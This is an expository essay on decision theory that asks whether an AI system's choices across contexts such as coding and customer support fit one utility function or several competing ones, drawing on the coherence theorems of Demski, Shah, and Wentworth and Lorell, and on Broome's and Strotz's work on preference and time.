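# Whether an AI system's decisions form one coherent utility function or several competing ones

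## Decision points, utility functions and Pareto improvements

An AI system may have several goals, although people who study such systems tend to talk about its goal in the singular. In one day the same language model may write software for one user, answer another's complaint about a bill and shorten a contract for a third. It could pursue one aim when it writes code and another when it deals with customers, and the two aims could conflict. The survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) includes this problem among the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. Such an agent consists of parts, which "can work at cross purposes".

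Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choice, covers whether a set of choices is coherent. Philosophers and economists developed most of its vocabulary for human choosers, and they disagree about what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many economists identify a preference with a disposition to choose, while most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgment that explains the choice. The first definition is more practical for an AI system because anyone can record what the system picks. Under that definition, a system "believes" something to the extent that it acts on a probability, and it "wants" whatever its choices favour, whether or not it has an inner life.

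### Decision points and policies

A decision point is one occasion on which a system chooses. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, defines it in the essay *coherent care* as a subjective state and a set of available actions. The subjective state represents what the system believes and wants at that moment, using probabilities for how things stand and numbers for how good each outcome would be. Some decision theories also require an account of what would cause what, and Demski leaves the exact format open.

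Suppose a model is repairing a program and a test has failed. The model puts an 80% probability on a fault in one particular file, and it can either edit that file or ask the user. That is one decision point. If the model runs a second test and the probability falls to 60%, it faces a new decision point with the same two actions. Under Demski's definition, the utilities assigned to good and bad outcomes can also differ between decision points, which is why conflict within a system is possible.

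A context is a group of decision points of one kind, such as all those in coding tasks. Some researchers expect a system's preferences to differ between contexts. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* criticizes the idea that agents use one utility function everywhere. The essay draws on shard theory, a hypothesis about how learning forms values. In shard theory, values are "inherently contextual influences on decision making" that reinforcement strengthens or weakens.

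A policy specifies what the system does at every decision point. It is nearly the same as what game theorists call a pure strategy, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes as specifying a player's choice for each time she has to choose. A policy also covers decision points that are never reached, so it includes what the model would have done if the second test had passed, even if the test fails. Two decision points with two actions each allow four policies, and twenty such decision points allow more than a million. Someone can try to improve a policy by changing the action at one decision point or at several together, and some improvements are possible only by changing several together.

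### Utility functions

A system's ranking of options is complete if it can rank any two of them. It is transitive if, whenever the system ranks B at least as high as A and C at least as high as B, it also ranks C at least as high as A. If a ranking of a finite set of options is both complete and transitive, one can give each option a number so that higher-ranked options get higher numbers. These numbers represent only the order of the options, so their averages are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which an even chance between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance between options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which is now higher than the first.

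A system that acts under uncertainty needs numbers it can average. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, derived them from choices between lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. She can choose either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that yields Cardiff or Amsterdam. If she has no preference between the two when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 3/4.

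The expected utility of an option is the average that such a scale makes possible. Multiply the number for each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, and add up:

EU = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + …

A utility function, u in the formula, assigns numbers to outcomes such that the system prefers the option with the higher expected number. In the faulty program example, suppose a repaired program has a utility of 10, a broken one 0, and a delay while the user replies 7. If the edit has an 80% chance of repairing the program, its expected utility is 8, so the model edits the file. If the chance is 60%, the expected utility is only 6, so the model asks the user. The utility function is the same in both cases, so different behaviour on two occasions is not by itself evidence of different aims.

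Some patterns of choice fit no utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function exists exactly when an agent's preferences are complete and transitive and also satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that if B is at least as good as A, replacing A with B in a larger lottery never makes that lottery worse.

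People readily break independence. The standard example comes from the economist Maurice Allais, and one version uses a draw from 100 tickets. Many people take a sure $2,400 over a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 of the tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many of them also prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34. The second pair of offers is the first pair with $2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets on both sides, so no assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits both choices. Someone who makes both choices has no utility function over money, which is different from having two that compete. Coherence arguments hold that anyone who breaks the conditions is liable to lose things she values. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) points out that this does not mean an advanced AI system must meet them.

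A utility function may describe an agent's choices without having a counterpart inside the agent. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as his budget allows. Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no options fall in between. An observer can describe him equally well as pricing a life at $510,000 or at $590,000. Robert himself may never have thought of a figure, perhaps because he would find it taboo. Similarly, a per-context utility is the utility function that best describes a system's choices within one context, but it may have no counterpart inside the system, and more than one function may fit the choices.

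### Why two utilities have no common scale

The numbers for the three holidays were arbitrary at both ends. Put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, and Bangkok lands on 4, still three quarters of the way up. In general, if u describes a system's choices, then so does

u′ = a·u + b

for any positive number a and any number b. The reason is short. The expected value of u′ is a times the expected value of u, plus b, and multiplying every option's score by the same positive number and adding the same constant leaves the options in the same order. Only a negative a would turn the order upside down, and an a of zero would erase it. Yudkowsky draws the consequence that it makes no sense to ask how much utility someone has scored by the end of her life, since one could add or subtract a million without changing anything she did.

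This freedom is harmless with one utility function but causes trouble with two, because each can be rescaled independently of the other. For example, two travellers might both prefer Cardiff to Bangkok to Amsterdam, and both be indifferent at the same 3/4 chance. If one of them can go to Cardiff and the other to Bangkok, we can't tell from this information whether total satisfaction depends on who goes where. One traveller may love Cardiff while the other merely dislikes it least, and their choices would look identical.

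A coding utility and a support utility can take the place of the two travellers. The system's choices within coding tasks determine the coding utility, apart from its a and b, and its choices within support tasks do the same for the support utility. Neither set of choices determines the exchange rate between the two, which is how much of one the system would give up to gain one unit of the other. Either a person has to set that rate, or it has to be inferred from choices in which the system trades coding against support.

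### Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that is better by at least one of several utilities and worse by none, so identifying one requires no exchange rate between the utilities. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. The term is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto and is usually applied to groups of people. Miller (1998), in *Pareto principle*, imagines a group that has shared out a basket of fruit, say an apple, two peaches and a dozen cherries each. Under the principle, the group should make any exchange that gives at least one person more enjoyment and nobody less, and continue until no such exchange remains.

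The definition of a Pareto improvement compares each utility only with its own value before the change, so multiplying a utility by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't affect the result. The definition doesn't settle whether a change is better overall when it raises one utility and lowers another. A policy that maximizes one utility and does nothing for the others can also be Pareto-optimal.

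A single agent's choices can also leave room for a Pareto improvement. Alice, another of Yudkowsky's characters, has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she had made no trades, she would have 3 more apples and just as many oranges. She lost apples because she gave 4 for each orange she bought and accepted only 2 and then 3 for the ones she sold. An observer who knows that Alice likes apples can see that something went wrong, even without knowing how she values oranges against apples.

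### The shared-hour example

Let one AI system do a coding task and a support task, the second of which consists in answering customers' questions. At each task the system has an hour of shared computing time at its disposal. It can keep the hour, which adds 1 to that task's utility, or release it, which adds 3 to the other task's utility. (Perhaps each hour falls at a time when the other task is busier.) This is the shared-hour example. It has two decision points with two actions each, and therefore four policies:

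| At the coding task | At the support task | Result (coding, support) |
|---|---|---|
| keep | keep | (1, 1) |
| keep | release | (4, 0) |
| release | keep | (0, 4) |
| release | release | (3, 3) |

In the second row, the coding utility gains 1 from its own hour and 3 from the other, and the support utility gains nothing. The third row is the reverse.

Suppose the system judges each choice by the utility of the task at hand. Keeping the coding hour raises the coding utility by 1 whatever the system does at the support task, from 0 to 1 if it keeps the support hour and from 3 to 4 if it releases it. The same is true of the support hour and the support utility, so the system keeps both hours and ends at (1, 1). Releasing both would have given (3, 3), which is a Pareto improvement, but the system must change both choices to get there. If it releases only the coding hour, the coding utility drops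 from 1 to 0.

This is the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) includes a version with the same numbers. Bill and Rose each own a cap, and each prefers the other's. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, both get 1 when they keep their caps and 3 when they exchange them. If only one gives a cap away, the giver gets 0 and the other person gets 4. Bill and Rose can be expected to have separate interests, but in the shared-hour example both choices belong to one system with one policy. Demski holds that the decision points of a single agent should not work against each other, which he calls an anti-conflict principle.

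Of the four policies, only the first, with result (1, 1), is not Pareto-optimal. At (4, 0), support can gain only if coding loses, and the reverse is true at (0, 4). Tossing a coin between those two results would give each utility function an average of 2, which is better than keeping both hours and worse than releasing both.

Adding up each pair to find the best policy assumes that the two utilities share a common scale. As the numbers stand, (3, 3) has the highest total, with 6 against 4, 4 and 2. Multiplying the coding utility by 10 changes no choice that the system makes by that utility, but it turns (3, 3) into (30, 3), with a total of 33, and (4, 0) into (40, 0), with a total of 40. The highest total now belongs to a policy that leaves the support task with nothing. Keeping both hours now gives (10, 1), which is still worse than (30, 3) by both utilities.

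A system that reaches (4, 0) might be maximizing a single utility function that counts only coding, and one that reaches (3, 3) might be maximizing a single function that weights coding and support equally. Under certain conditions, a theorem links every Pareto-optimal policy to a weighted sum of this kind, which multiplies each utility by a fixed non-negative number and adds the results. For a real-world system, with thousands of decision points and no table of results, we would look for one utility function under which the policy's action at every decision point has at least as high an expected utility as any other available action, given what the system believes at that point. The question is whether such a function exists and how one could tell.

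## What a single utility function has to be about

Some utility function always fits a system's choices if the function may assign numbers to anything. In the shared-hour example, the system keeps both hours and ends at (1, 1), although releasing both would have given (3, 3). If an observer scores the actions instead of the resulting work, with 1 for each hour kept and 0 for each hour released, then keeping both hours scores 2. This is the highest score of the four policies, so the system that seemed to work against itself is maximizing a single utility function.

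### A function that fits any behaviour

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gave the general recipe. Suppose an observer knows the whole policy, so that for any history h of states and actions she knows which action the system would take next. She then defines

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy scores 1 at every step, and any other policy gets a lower total. This method works as well for a robot that twitches on the floor as for a chess program. It needs a small change when actions affect how long the process lasts, because a system could then lose one point by departing from the policy to prolong a conversation and gain several more. Scoring every step after the first departure as 0 removes that incentive.

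The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions don't rule out any observed behaviour in a deterministic world. Most of them concern lotteries, but an observer of such a world sees only the one history the system brought about. The remaining condition, transitivity, can always be satisfied by ranking that history above the rest. Even Alice's trades, in which she loses three apples and gains nothing, are optimal if her favourite history is the one in which she makes exactly those trades.

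Maximizing some utility function is compatible with every behaviour, so an AI system that maximizes expected utility need not pursue goals in the way that worries people. Shah made this point against the argument that a very intelligent system would avoid any strategy that another improves on without any drawback, and must therefore maximize expected utility and pursue goals in that way. Shah dealt separately with the claim that people will build goal-directed systems anyway.

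Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that some functions are much more likely than others to describe a system that has become more coherent. In her example, which AI Impacts reproduces, a creature doesn't mind whether it trades blue balls for a red one at any rate between ten and fifteen to one. If it becomes more consistent, it is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to come to prefer one particular sequence of trades. Grace's claim is a judgment of plausibility, and AI Impacts adds that the pressure towards coherence may be too weak to matter.

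A simpler objection to Shah's function is that nobody can use it to predict what the policy will do. To write the function down, an observer must already know what the policy does after every history.

### The toy coherence theorem

The claim that a system has one utility function becomes substantive once someone specifies, before looking at the system's choices, what the function is about. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) proves this for a very simple kind of process. At each time step, the system takes an action, which may depend on the time and the current state, and the state and action together determine the next state. The utility function depends only on the state at a final time T.

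If every final state has the same value, every policy is optimal, so the values cannot explain why a system follows one policy rather than another. Wentworth and Lorell call this the trivial case. Their theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only in this case, so no informative utility function over final states can describe them.

Suppose a system can move from any state to any other at every step, and it always stays where it is. When it starts in state X, it could move to state Y but stays, so X must be worth at least as much as Y. When it starts in Y, the same reasoning makes Y worth at least as much as X. This holds for every pair of states, so all states have equal value.

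The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of an earlier state is the value of the best final state that the system can still reach from it:

V[S, t] = the highest V[S′, t+1] among the states S′ reachable from S in one step.

A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a reachable state with the highest V. Now suppose that from either of two starting points the system can move to state A or to state B, both at time t. From the first starting point it moves to A, which is optimal only if V[A, t] ≥ V[B, t]. From the second it moves to B, which is optimal only if V[B, t] ≥ V[A, t]. Both can hold only if

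V[A, t] = V[B, t].

An optimal policy that passes through A ends in the best final state reachable from A, whose value is V[A, t] by definition. The same is true of B. Since A and B have equal value, the two final states must also have equal value.

Such equalities can combine until every outcome has the same value. Suppose an assistant handles draft reports, each of which ends up published, archived or deleted. It publishes drafts that arrive by email and archives drafts that arrive by chat, though it could have done either with both, so "published" and "archived" must have equal value. If it never deletes a draft that it could have published or archived, a utility function that assigns 1 to "published", 1 to "archived" and 0 to "deleted" fits everything it does. But if it also deletes some drafts that it could have archived, and archives others that it could have deleted, then "deleted"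 must have the same value as the other two, and only the trivial case is left.

If the chain of equalities does not reach every final state, an informative utility function always exists. The equalities sort the final states into groups of equal value. The system's choices between groups can't run in a circle, since that would make those groups equal too, so we can number the groups from worst to best. A system that chooses inconsistently between two states may therefore still have one utility function. If it does, it is indifferent between those states.

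### Limits of the theorem

Wentworth and Lorell call the theorem a toy mainly because the process contains no uncertainty. They expect that random moves from one state to the next would be easy to add, but uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof", because a system that can't observe its current state can't assign a value to being in it. Such a system may also need to store information for later, and a full theorem would have to derive the system's probabilities as well as its values. Small mistakes do less damage, because if a policy comes within some margin of the best result, an inconsistent choice between A and B means that their values differ by no more than roughly that margin.

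The theorem restricts behaviour mainly because it allows rewards only at the end. If an observer could also assign rewards to earlier steps, she could reward whatever the policy does heavily enough to outweigh everything later, which would recreate Shah's function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence restricts behaviour when a system acts now to bring about something far off. They consider a system short-sighted if it fits a utility function only through near-term rewards.

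In the discussion under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a commenter objected that the theorem assumes much of what such theorems are supposed to prove. They usually start from preferences and derive a utility function over outcomes, whereas this one starts with values on outcomes and asks which policies fit. The commenter also wanted a reason to expect an advanced AI system to have such values. A coauthor replied that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave approximately as if it maximized a utility function over distant things. That argument applies to long-range planners, but not to a system that answers one question at a time.

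Another commenter noticed that the theorem excludes nothing if the process always begins in the same place and its paths never meet again. Each path then leads to its own final state, and we can always suppose that the system wanted to get there. This is true of the shared-hour example, where four policies lead to four different results, so a utility function that ranks (1, 1) highest fits the system that keeps both hours. To exclude that function, we have to assume that more coding work and more support work are each better than less, which is not part of the theorem.

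Two paths also never reach the same state if each state records how the system got there. A third commenter described a building in which a front door and a side door both lead to Prize Room A and Prize Room B. If only the room counts, a policy that picks A from the front and B from the side can be optimal only if the rooms are worth the same. If histories in which the visitor has walked straight ahead earn a bonus of 3, that policy becomes the best one, because "Room A by the front door" and "Room A by the side door" are now different states.

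Banning histories from a utility function altogether would be too strict. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Aggregating utility across time* that a chess player may prefer some wins to others because of how the game went. An AI system might likewise care whether it told a lie on the way to a result. We need a way to decide which parts of a history may count.

### Blunt in code review, gentle in tutoring

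Suppose an AI system points out errors bluntly when it reviews code for professional programmers and gently when it tutors beginners. If the outcome is only the tone of the comment, a single utility function can fit both choices only if it values the two tones equally. If the outcome also includes the context, a utility function can fit any pattern of choices.

The utility function is better defined over what the comment brings about. Suppose the system believes that professionals correct an error 90% of the time after a blunt comment and 70% of the time after a gentle one, while beginners correct it only 40% of the time after a blunt comment, since many give up, and 70% after a gentle one. A utility function that assigns 1 to a corrected error and 0 to an uncorrected one gives a higher expected utility to bluntness in reviews (0.9 against 0.7) and to gentleness in tutoring (0.7 against 0.4).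 The system has the same aim in both situations and chooses differently only because it expects professionals and beginners to respond differently.

Different choices can reveal two aims only if the system's beliefs are the same in both cases. Suppose a student submits the same program through the review tool and the tutoring tool, and the system knows that she is the same person and would react the same way in both. It can either get the error fixed but discourage her, or leave the error and preserve her confidence. It chooses the first result in review and the second in tutoring. By the theorem's reasoning, it could still be indifferent between them.

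A price settles the matter. Suppose that in review the system spends an hour of computing time to get "fixed" when "spared" was free, and that in tutoring it spends an hour to get "spared" when "fixed" was free. Write the hours left over as 1 or 0, and assume that an hour left over is worth something. A single utility function u would have to satisfy

u(fixed, 0) ≥ u(spared, 1) > u(spared, 0) ≥ u(fixed, 1) > u(fixed, 0).

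The two choices give the "≥" signs, and the value of the spare hour gives the ">" signs. The chain implies that a number is greater than itself, so no utility function over results and leftover hours describes this system. Two utility functions, one for each context, describe it easily, one with "fixed" far above "spared" and one with the reverse. The system has two aims, and it gives up hours to advance each against the other.

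The only remaining way to defend a single aim is to count "fixed in a review" and "fixed in tutoring" as different outcomes. This breaks the chain because its two ends no longer refer to the same outcome. Sometimes this is just Shah's construction on a smaller scale, but not always, since the student may have wanted different things from the two tools.

### Broome's rule for telling outcomes apart

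The same problem arises in human choices. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences are circular. Maurice replies that staying home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering but not when he could have gone to Rome, so he has four options rather than three, and his preferences among the four are not circular.

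*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) examines redescribing outcomes as a general defence of the axioms. Redescription is hard to reject in a well-known case from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, she politely takes the small one, leaving the big one for her host. Taking the big apple is rude only when the host would get the small one.

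Broome worried that if people may always redescribe outcomes, transitivity no longer rules out any preferences. He therefore proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also offered an alternative that lets people draw whatever distinctions they like but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes when there is no reason to prefer one. Schwarz favours a similar approach for decision theory in general, which leaves the expected-utility rule unchanged and constrains the utility function.

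In the case of the student's program, whether the system has one aim or two depends on how the two tools differ. If they differ only in the name at the top of the screen, nobody has a reason to prefer "fixed" under one name to "fixed" under the other, so the outcomes are the same, the chain holds, and the system has two aims. If the student asked the reviewer for a frank verdict and the tutor for encouragement, there is a reason for the preference, and the system may have the single aim of treating people as they ask. If so, it should become blunt when the student asks the tutor for a frank verdict. If it stays gentle, it wasn't responding to her request.

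Broome's rule depends on a judgment about what it is rational to prefer, and that judgment doesn't come from the system's choices. Broome concluded, in the case of people, that anyone who agrees with David Hume that any consistent set of preferences is rational can't accept the rule. For an AI system the difficulty is practical, because its values may be strange. If a system really did care about the name at the top of the screen, it would have one odd aim, but Broome's rule would count that aim as two.

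James Dreier's alternative relies on the chooser's own attitudes. As Mamou reports it, Dreier would have Maurice compare mountaineering with staying home when he could have gone to Rome. Maurice can never face that choice, but if he prefers staying home, Dreier counts his circle as rational. Mamou answers with two variations. Mauricette makes the same three choices because she gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed home. Her choices make sense, but nothing in her story suggests that she would pass Dreier's test. Alanis is like Mauricette but does pass, because she enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome even more than skiing. Mamou holds that passing doesn't justify Alanis's circle, because the circle comes from how she feels about Rome and home, while the test compares home with mountaineering. Mamou concludes that one needs an account of how the chooser represents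 the options.

With an AI system, a tester can check part of that account by experiment. She can change the student's request while keeping the tool's name, then change the name while keeping the request, and see which change affects the system's choice. If only the name affects it, she knows what the system responds to, but she still needs something like Broome's rule to decide whether to call that an aim.

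## The anti-conflict principle

In *Coherent Care* (27 February 2026), Demski argues that the decision points of a single agent should not work against each other. Separate agents can have conflicting utilities without either being at fault. Two companies that compete for the same customers work against each other, for example, and each may be choosing well. Demski's claim therefore needs some account of what makes several decisions the decisions of one agent, and much of his essay is preparation for one.

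### Decision points and decision problems

Demski distinguishes three purposes for decision theory: giving good advice, guiding the design of systems that choose well, and describing agency as it occurs in nature. People who think of decision theory as advice usually treat a decision problem as a single decision point, at which the theorist recommends an action. Demski objects that this leaves out how the person came to be in that position.

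In one of his examples, a predictor presents someone with two transparent boxes, a small one that always contains money and a large one. The predictor has filled the large box only if he foresaw that she would leave the small one behind on seeing the large one full. If she sees it full and we consider only this decision point, she should take both boxes, since she can see the money in each. But if the predictor never errs, a person who would take both boxes never sees the large one full. She gets only the contents of the small box, while a person who would leave the small box gets the contents of the large one.

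To capture this, Demski defines a decision problem as a function. Its input is a decision procedure, which returns an action for any decision point and is therefore effectively a policy. Its output is a record of what happened and a number for how well things went, both of which may depend on chance. The function has no access to the procedure's code, but it can call the procedure at several decision points. In the problem with the boxes, it calls the procedure once to determine what the person would do if she saw a full large box, and again when she faces the boxes as the predictor has filled them.

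Under this definition, some problems also can't arise for some agents. In the Smoking Lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a genetic condition causes both smoking and cancer, so smokers get cancer more often. Under a theory that evaluates acts only by what they cause, people who enjoy smoking should smoke. If everyone follows that theory, everyone smokes, and smoking is no longer correlated with cancer. The problem's statistics are then either false or about people who choose in some other way. The smoker's beliefs at the time of the decision are consistent with each other, so they don't reveal this mismatch. Finding it requires working out what would happen if the people in the problem followed the theory.

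A decision problem can use the same procedure at more than one decision point, which is the important feature for a system with several aims. Each point has one set of probabilities and one utility function, so conflict can arise only between points. If the utility functions at two points differ, we can ask whether the choices at one point help or hinder the aims at the other. Demski counts a problem as single-agent if all its decision points cooperate or share a purpose.

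### The argument from nature

Demski bases the anti-conflict principle on what agents in the world are like. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats, and a heart pumps blood. He describes an agent as a large number of such fortunate coincidences, joined by a web of purposes. An agent's parts mostly don't fight each other. Advice should serve the purposes of the person who receives it, so advice to an agent "should not suggest infighting".

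Demski's opponents hold that the best action and the best policy are separate questions, and that their answers may differ without contradiction. The philosopher William MacAskill takes this view of the prisoner's dilemma. He writes that defecting can be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. In the shared-hour example, he could say that the system acts rightly each time it keeps an hour, and also that releasing both hours is the better policy. Demski thinks this overlooks what an agent is. If an agent is a collection of decisions with a continuing purpose, an adviser who tells it to keep the hour on both occasions serves neither the coding work nor the support work.

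The argument infers how one should advise agents from how they mostly are. This inference also needs the premise that the adviser is speaking to the whole agent. If she is speaking only to the coding decision point, which values coding alone, she should tell it to keep the hour.

### The Pareto test

Demski's first attempt to make the principle exact uses the preferences of every decision point that a problem consults. If some other policy would be a Pareto improvement by those preferences, the decision points are in conflict. In symbols, let U_d(π) be the expected utility of policy π according to the probabilities and the utility function at decision point d. A policy π fails the test if there is another policy π′ with

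U_d(π′) ≥ U_d(π) for every decision point d that the problem consults, and U_d(π′) > U_d(π) for at least one of them.

He offers this test tentatively, saying that it "isn't a terrible formalization". He is also interested in other options, including one that builds on Geometric UDT, his proposal for choosing when one is unsure what to care about, but he hasn't fully worked that out either. He is more confident of the principle than of any particular test. He thinks that even people who favour updateful choice, which relies on an agent's current beliefs, should accept some principle of this kind. The test is more open to dispute when beliefs about what has happened differ between decision points, as in the counterfactual mugging thought experiment.

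The definition also doesn't specify which decision points count when the policy affects which ones the system faces. Someone sees an empty large box if they would take both boxes, and a full one if they would leave the small box. The shared-hour example avoids this difficulty because the system faces both tasks whatever its policy.

In that example, the test detects a conflict because both utilities would be higher at (3, 3) than at (1, 1). It also detects the conflict over the student's program, where the system gave up an hour to get "fixed" in code review and another hour to get "spared" in tutoring. Suppose each context's utility counts the results of both submissions. If the system had taken the free result each time, it would still have ended with one "fixed" and one "spared", but with two more hours, which both utilities favour.

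A policy can be Pareto-optimal even if one part of the system exploits another, as when the system keeps the coding hour and releases the support hour, with result (4, 0). *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines a relation that detects this. One decision point trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other's choice. At (4, 0), the support utility would rise from 0 to 3 if the system also released the coding hour, so the support decision point does not trust the coding one. At (1, 1), neither point trusts the other. They trust each other only at (3, 3), although each utility would still be higher if the system kept the hour for that task and released the other.

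Failing the test also doesn't prove that a system has several aims. In another example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a red and a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of that choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent picks one button at a time and thinks it presses red in the other round with probability q. Pressing red is then worth 5q dollars on average and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q), so red looks better whenever q is above 2/3. An agent with that belief in both rounds presses red twice. Pressing green twice would have given both decision points higher utility, so the choices conflict under the Pareto test, even though both utilities count the same money.

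The agent in the button example has failed to coordinate with itself. An early version of updateless decision theory can make this mistake because it picks each action separately, using the agent's original beliefs. Its inventor, Wei Dai, corrected it by having the agent choose its whole policy at once, which leaves the agent's goals unchanged. But in the shared-hour example, choosing the whole policy at once does not settle which policy to choose, because the coding utility ranks (4, 0) highest and the support utility ranks (0, 4) highest. So after a system fails the Pareto test, a tester still has to compare the utilities at its different decision points before concluding that it has more than one aim.

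### Earlier selves and later selves

Economists studied a similar problem long before anyone applied it to AI systems. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) models a person who makes a plan and later overturns it because of how she weighs the present against the future, even though she has learned nothing new.

Suppose staying up late gives a woman 3 units of pleasure that day and takes away 5 units through tiredness the next day. She always counts the current day in full and every later day at half. On Monday she thinks about Tuesday night. Both effects lie in the future, so the pleasure counts for 1.5 and the tiredness for 2.5, and she plans to go to bed early on Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, the pleasure counts for 3 and the tiredness still counts for 2.5, so she stays up.

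Her plan would survive if each further day of delay multiplied the weight of an event by the same factor, δ. On Monday, she would value a late Tuesday night at 3δ − 5δ², which is δ times her Tuesday value of 3 − 5δ. The two values always have the same sign, so she would want the same thing on both days. Strotz showed that only a constant rate of this kind keeps plans consistent in his model. A person who discounts in another way can bind herself in advance or choose the best plan among those she will later be willing to carry out. He called the second strategy consistent planning.

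Later economists treated a person's successive selves as different people. In 1973 Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari modelled each period as a separate player in a game and looked for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. One can then judge the result by the Pareto standard, with one utility for each self. *Efficiency and Equilibrium when Preferences are Time-Inconsistent* is one paper on this question of efficiency.

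The woman in the example fails by this standard. Suppose she stays up every night from Monday to Sunday, and nothing after Sunday counts. Monday is worth 3, and each of the other six days is worth −2 because she is tired from the night before. On Monday she values the week at 3 − 6 = −3. On Tuesday she values what remains at −2 − 5 = −7, and the figure is negative on every other day too. If she went to bed early every night, all the figures would be 0, which is a Pareto improvement by the utilities of all seven selves. But on any one night, staying up gives her more present utility whatever she does on the others, so consistent planning doesn't help her and she has to bind herself. If she could do so on Monday, she would most like to stay up that night and bind herself for the rest of the week, which would leave her tired on Tuesday.

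In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) generalized the problem from people's plans to theories of what people have reason to do. A theory is self-defeating if it fails by its own standard. Parfit writes that this objection "uniquely, needs no assumptions". The Pareto test has a similar advantage because it evaluates a policy using only utilities that the system already has.

Adams (1989) sets out Parfit's distinctions between kinds of self-defeat in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*. Self-defeat is direct if it results from doing what the theory recommends, and indirect if it results from trying to do so or being disposed to do so. It is individual if one person's adherence frustrates her own aims, and collective if everyone's adherence frustrates the aims of all. The theory that each person should do what is best for herself is directly and collectively self-defeating in a prisoner's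 dilemma. Bill and Rose both follow it successfully when they keep their caps, and each ends up with 1 instead of 3.

Parfit recognized that one person can do the same to herself in what he called intertemporal dilemmas. The woman who stays up every night follows the theory that people should do what best achieves their present aims. She follows it correctly on all seven days, yet the week goes worse than it could have, judged by her aims on each of those days.

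Parfit did not conclude that such theories must be false. The self-interest theory applies to each person's choices separately, and each person who follows it does better for herself than if she alone had ignored it. One can defend the present-aim theory in the same way, since it applies to a person's choices at one time. Self-defeat is a more serious objection to a morality that a whole group is supposed to share. Parfit thought that ordinary morality fails in this way and that people ought to revise it. For example, when every parent puts her own children first, all the children can do worse as a result.

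Given Parfit's distinction, Demski has to show that advice to an agent resembles a morality for a group more than self-interested advice to each member. For an AI system, there is a practical reason to think so. Bill can't decide what Rose will do, but a developer who retrains a model can change what it does in coding and in support at the same time. She can therefore adopt the policy that leads to (3, 3), and she has no reason to prefer (1, 1) if she cares about either task.

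### Do an agent's parts mostly not fight?

The woman who stays up late is also a counterexample to Demski's premise about nature. She is one person by any ordinary standard, and on Monday she wants to prevent what she will want to do on Tuesday. The example is plausible, since economists commonly use discounting of this shape in applied work and cite psychological studies to support it.

Demski could reply that he allows for exceptions, and that this one is small compared with the cooperation around it. When the woman stays up later than she planned, her heart, lungs and eyes still work together, and she uses what she learned years ago to do whatever keeps her awake. She also sees the late nights as a problem. If she gives her phone to a friend at ten o'clock, she is trying to stop one part of her life from spoiling another, in keeping with the anti-conflict principle.

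The situations that shaped such preferences may not even have involved conflict. According to one evolutionary explanation, rewards in those situations usually arrived at uncertain times, so the best preferences made an individual patient while the rewards were far off and impatient once they were close. This change of mind causes inconsistent behaviour only when someone with the same preferences meets an unusual kind of choice. If that choice keeps coming up, she can learn to bind herself against her later impatience.

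Some economists also describe temptation with a single set of preferences, in which the effort of resisting it counts as a drawback. On this account, the woman goes to bed early only if the benefit outweighs both the lost pleasure and the effort of resisting. She gives away her phone because an evening without the temptation spares her that effort. Her utility function must therefore cover what she was tempted to do as well as what she did. Broome's rule allows this, since the effort is a good reason to prefer one evening to another.

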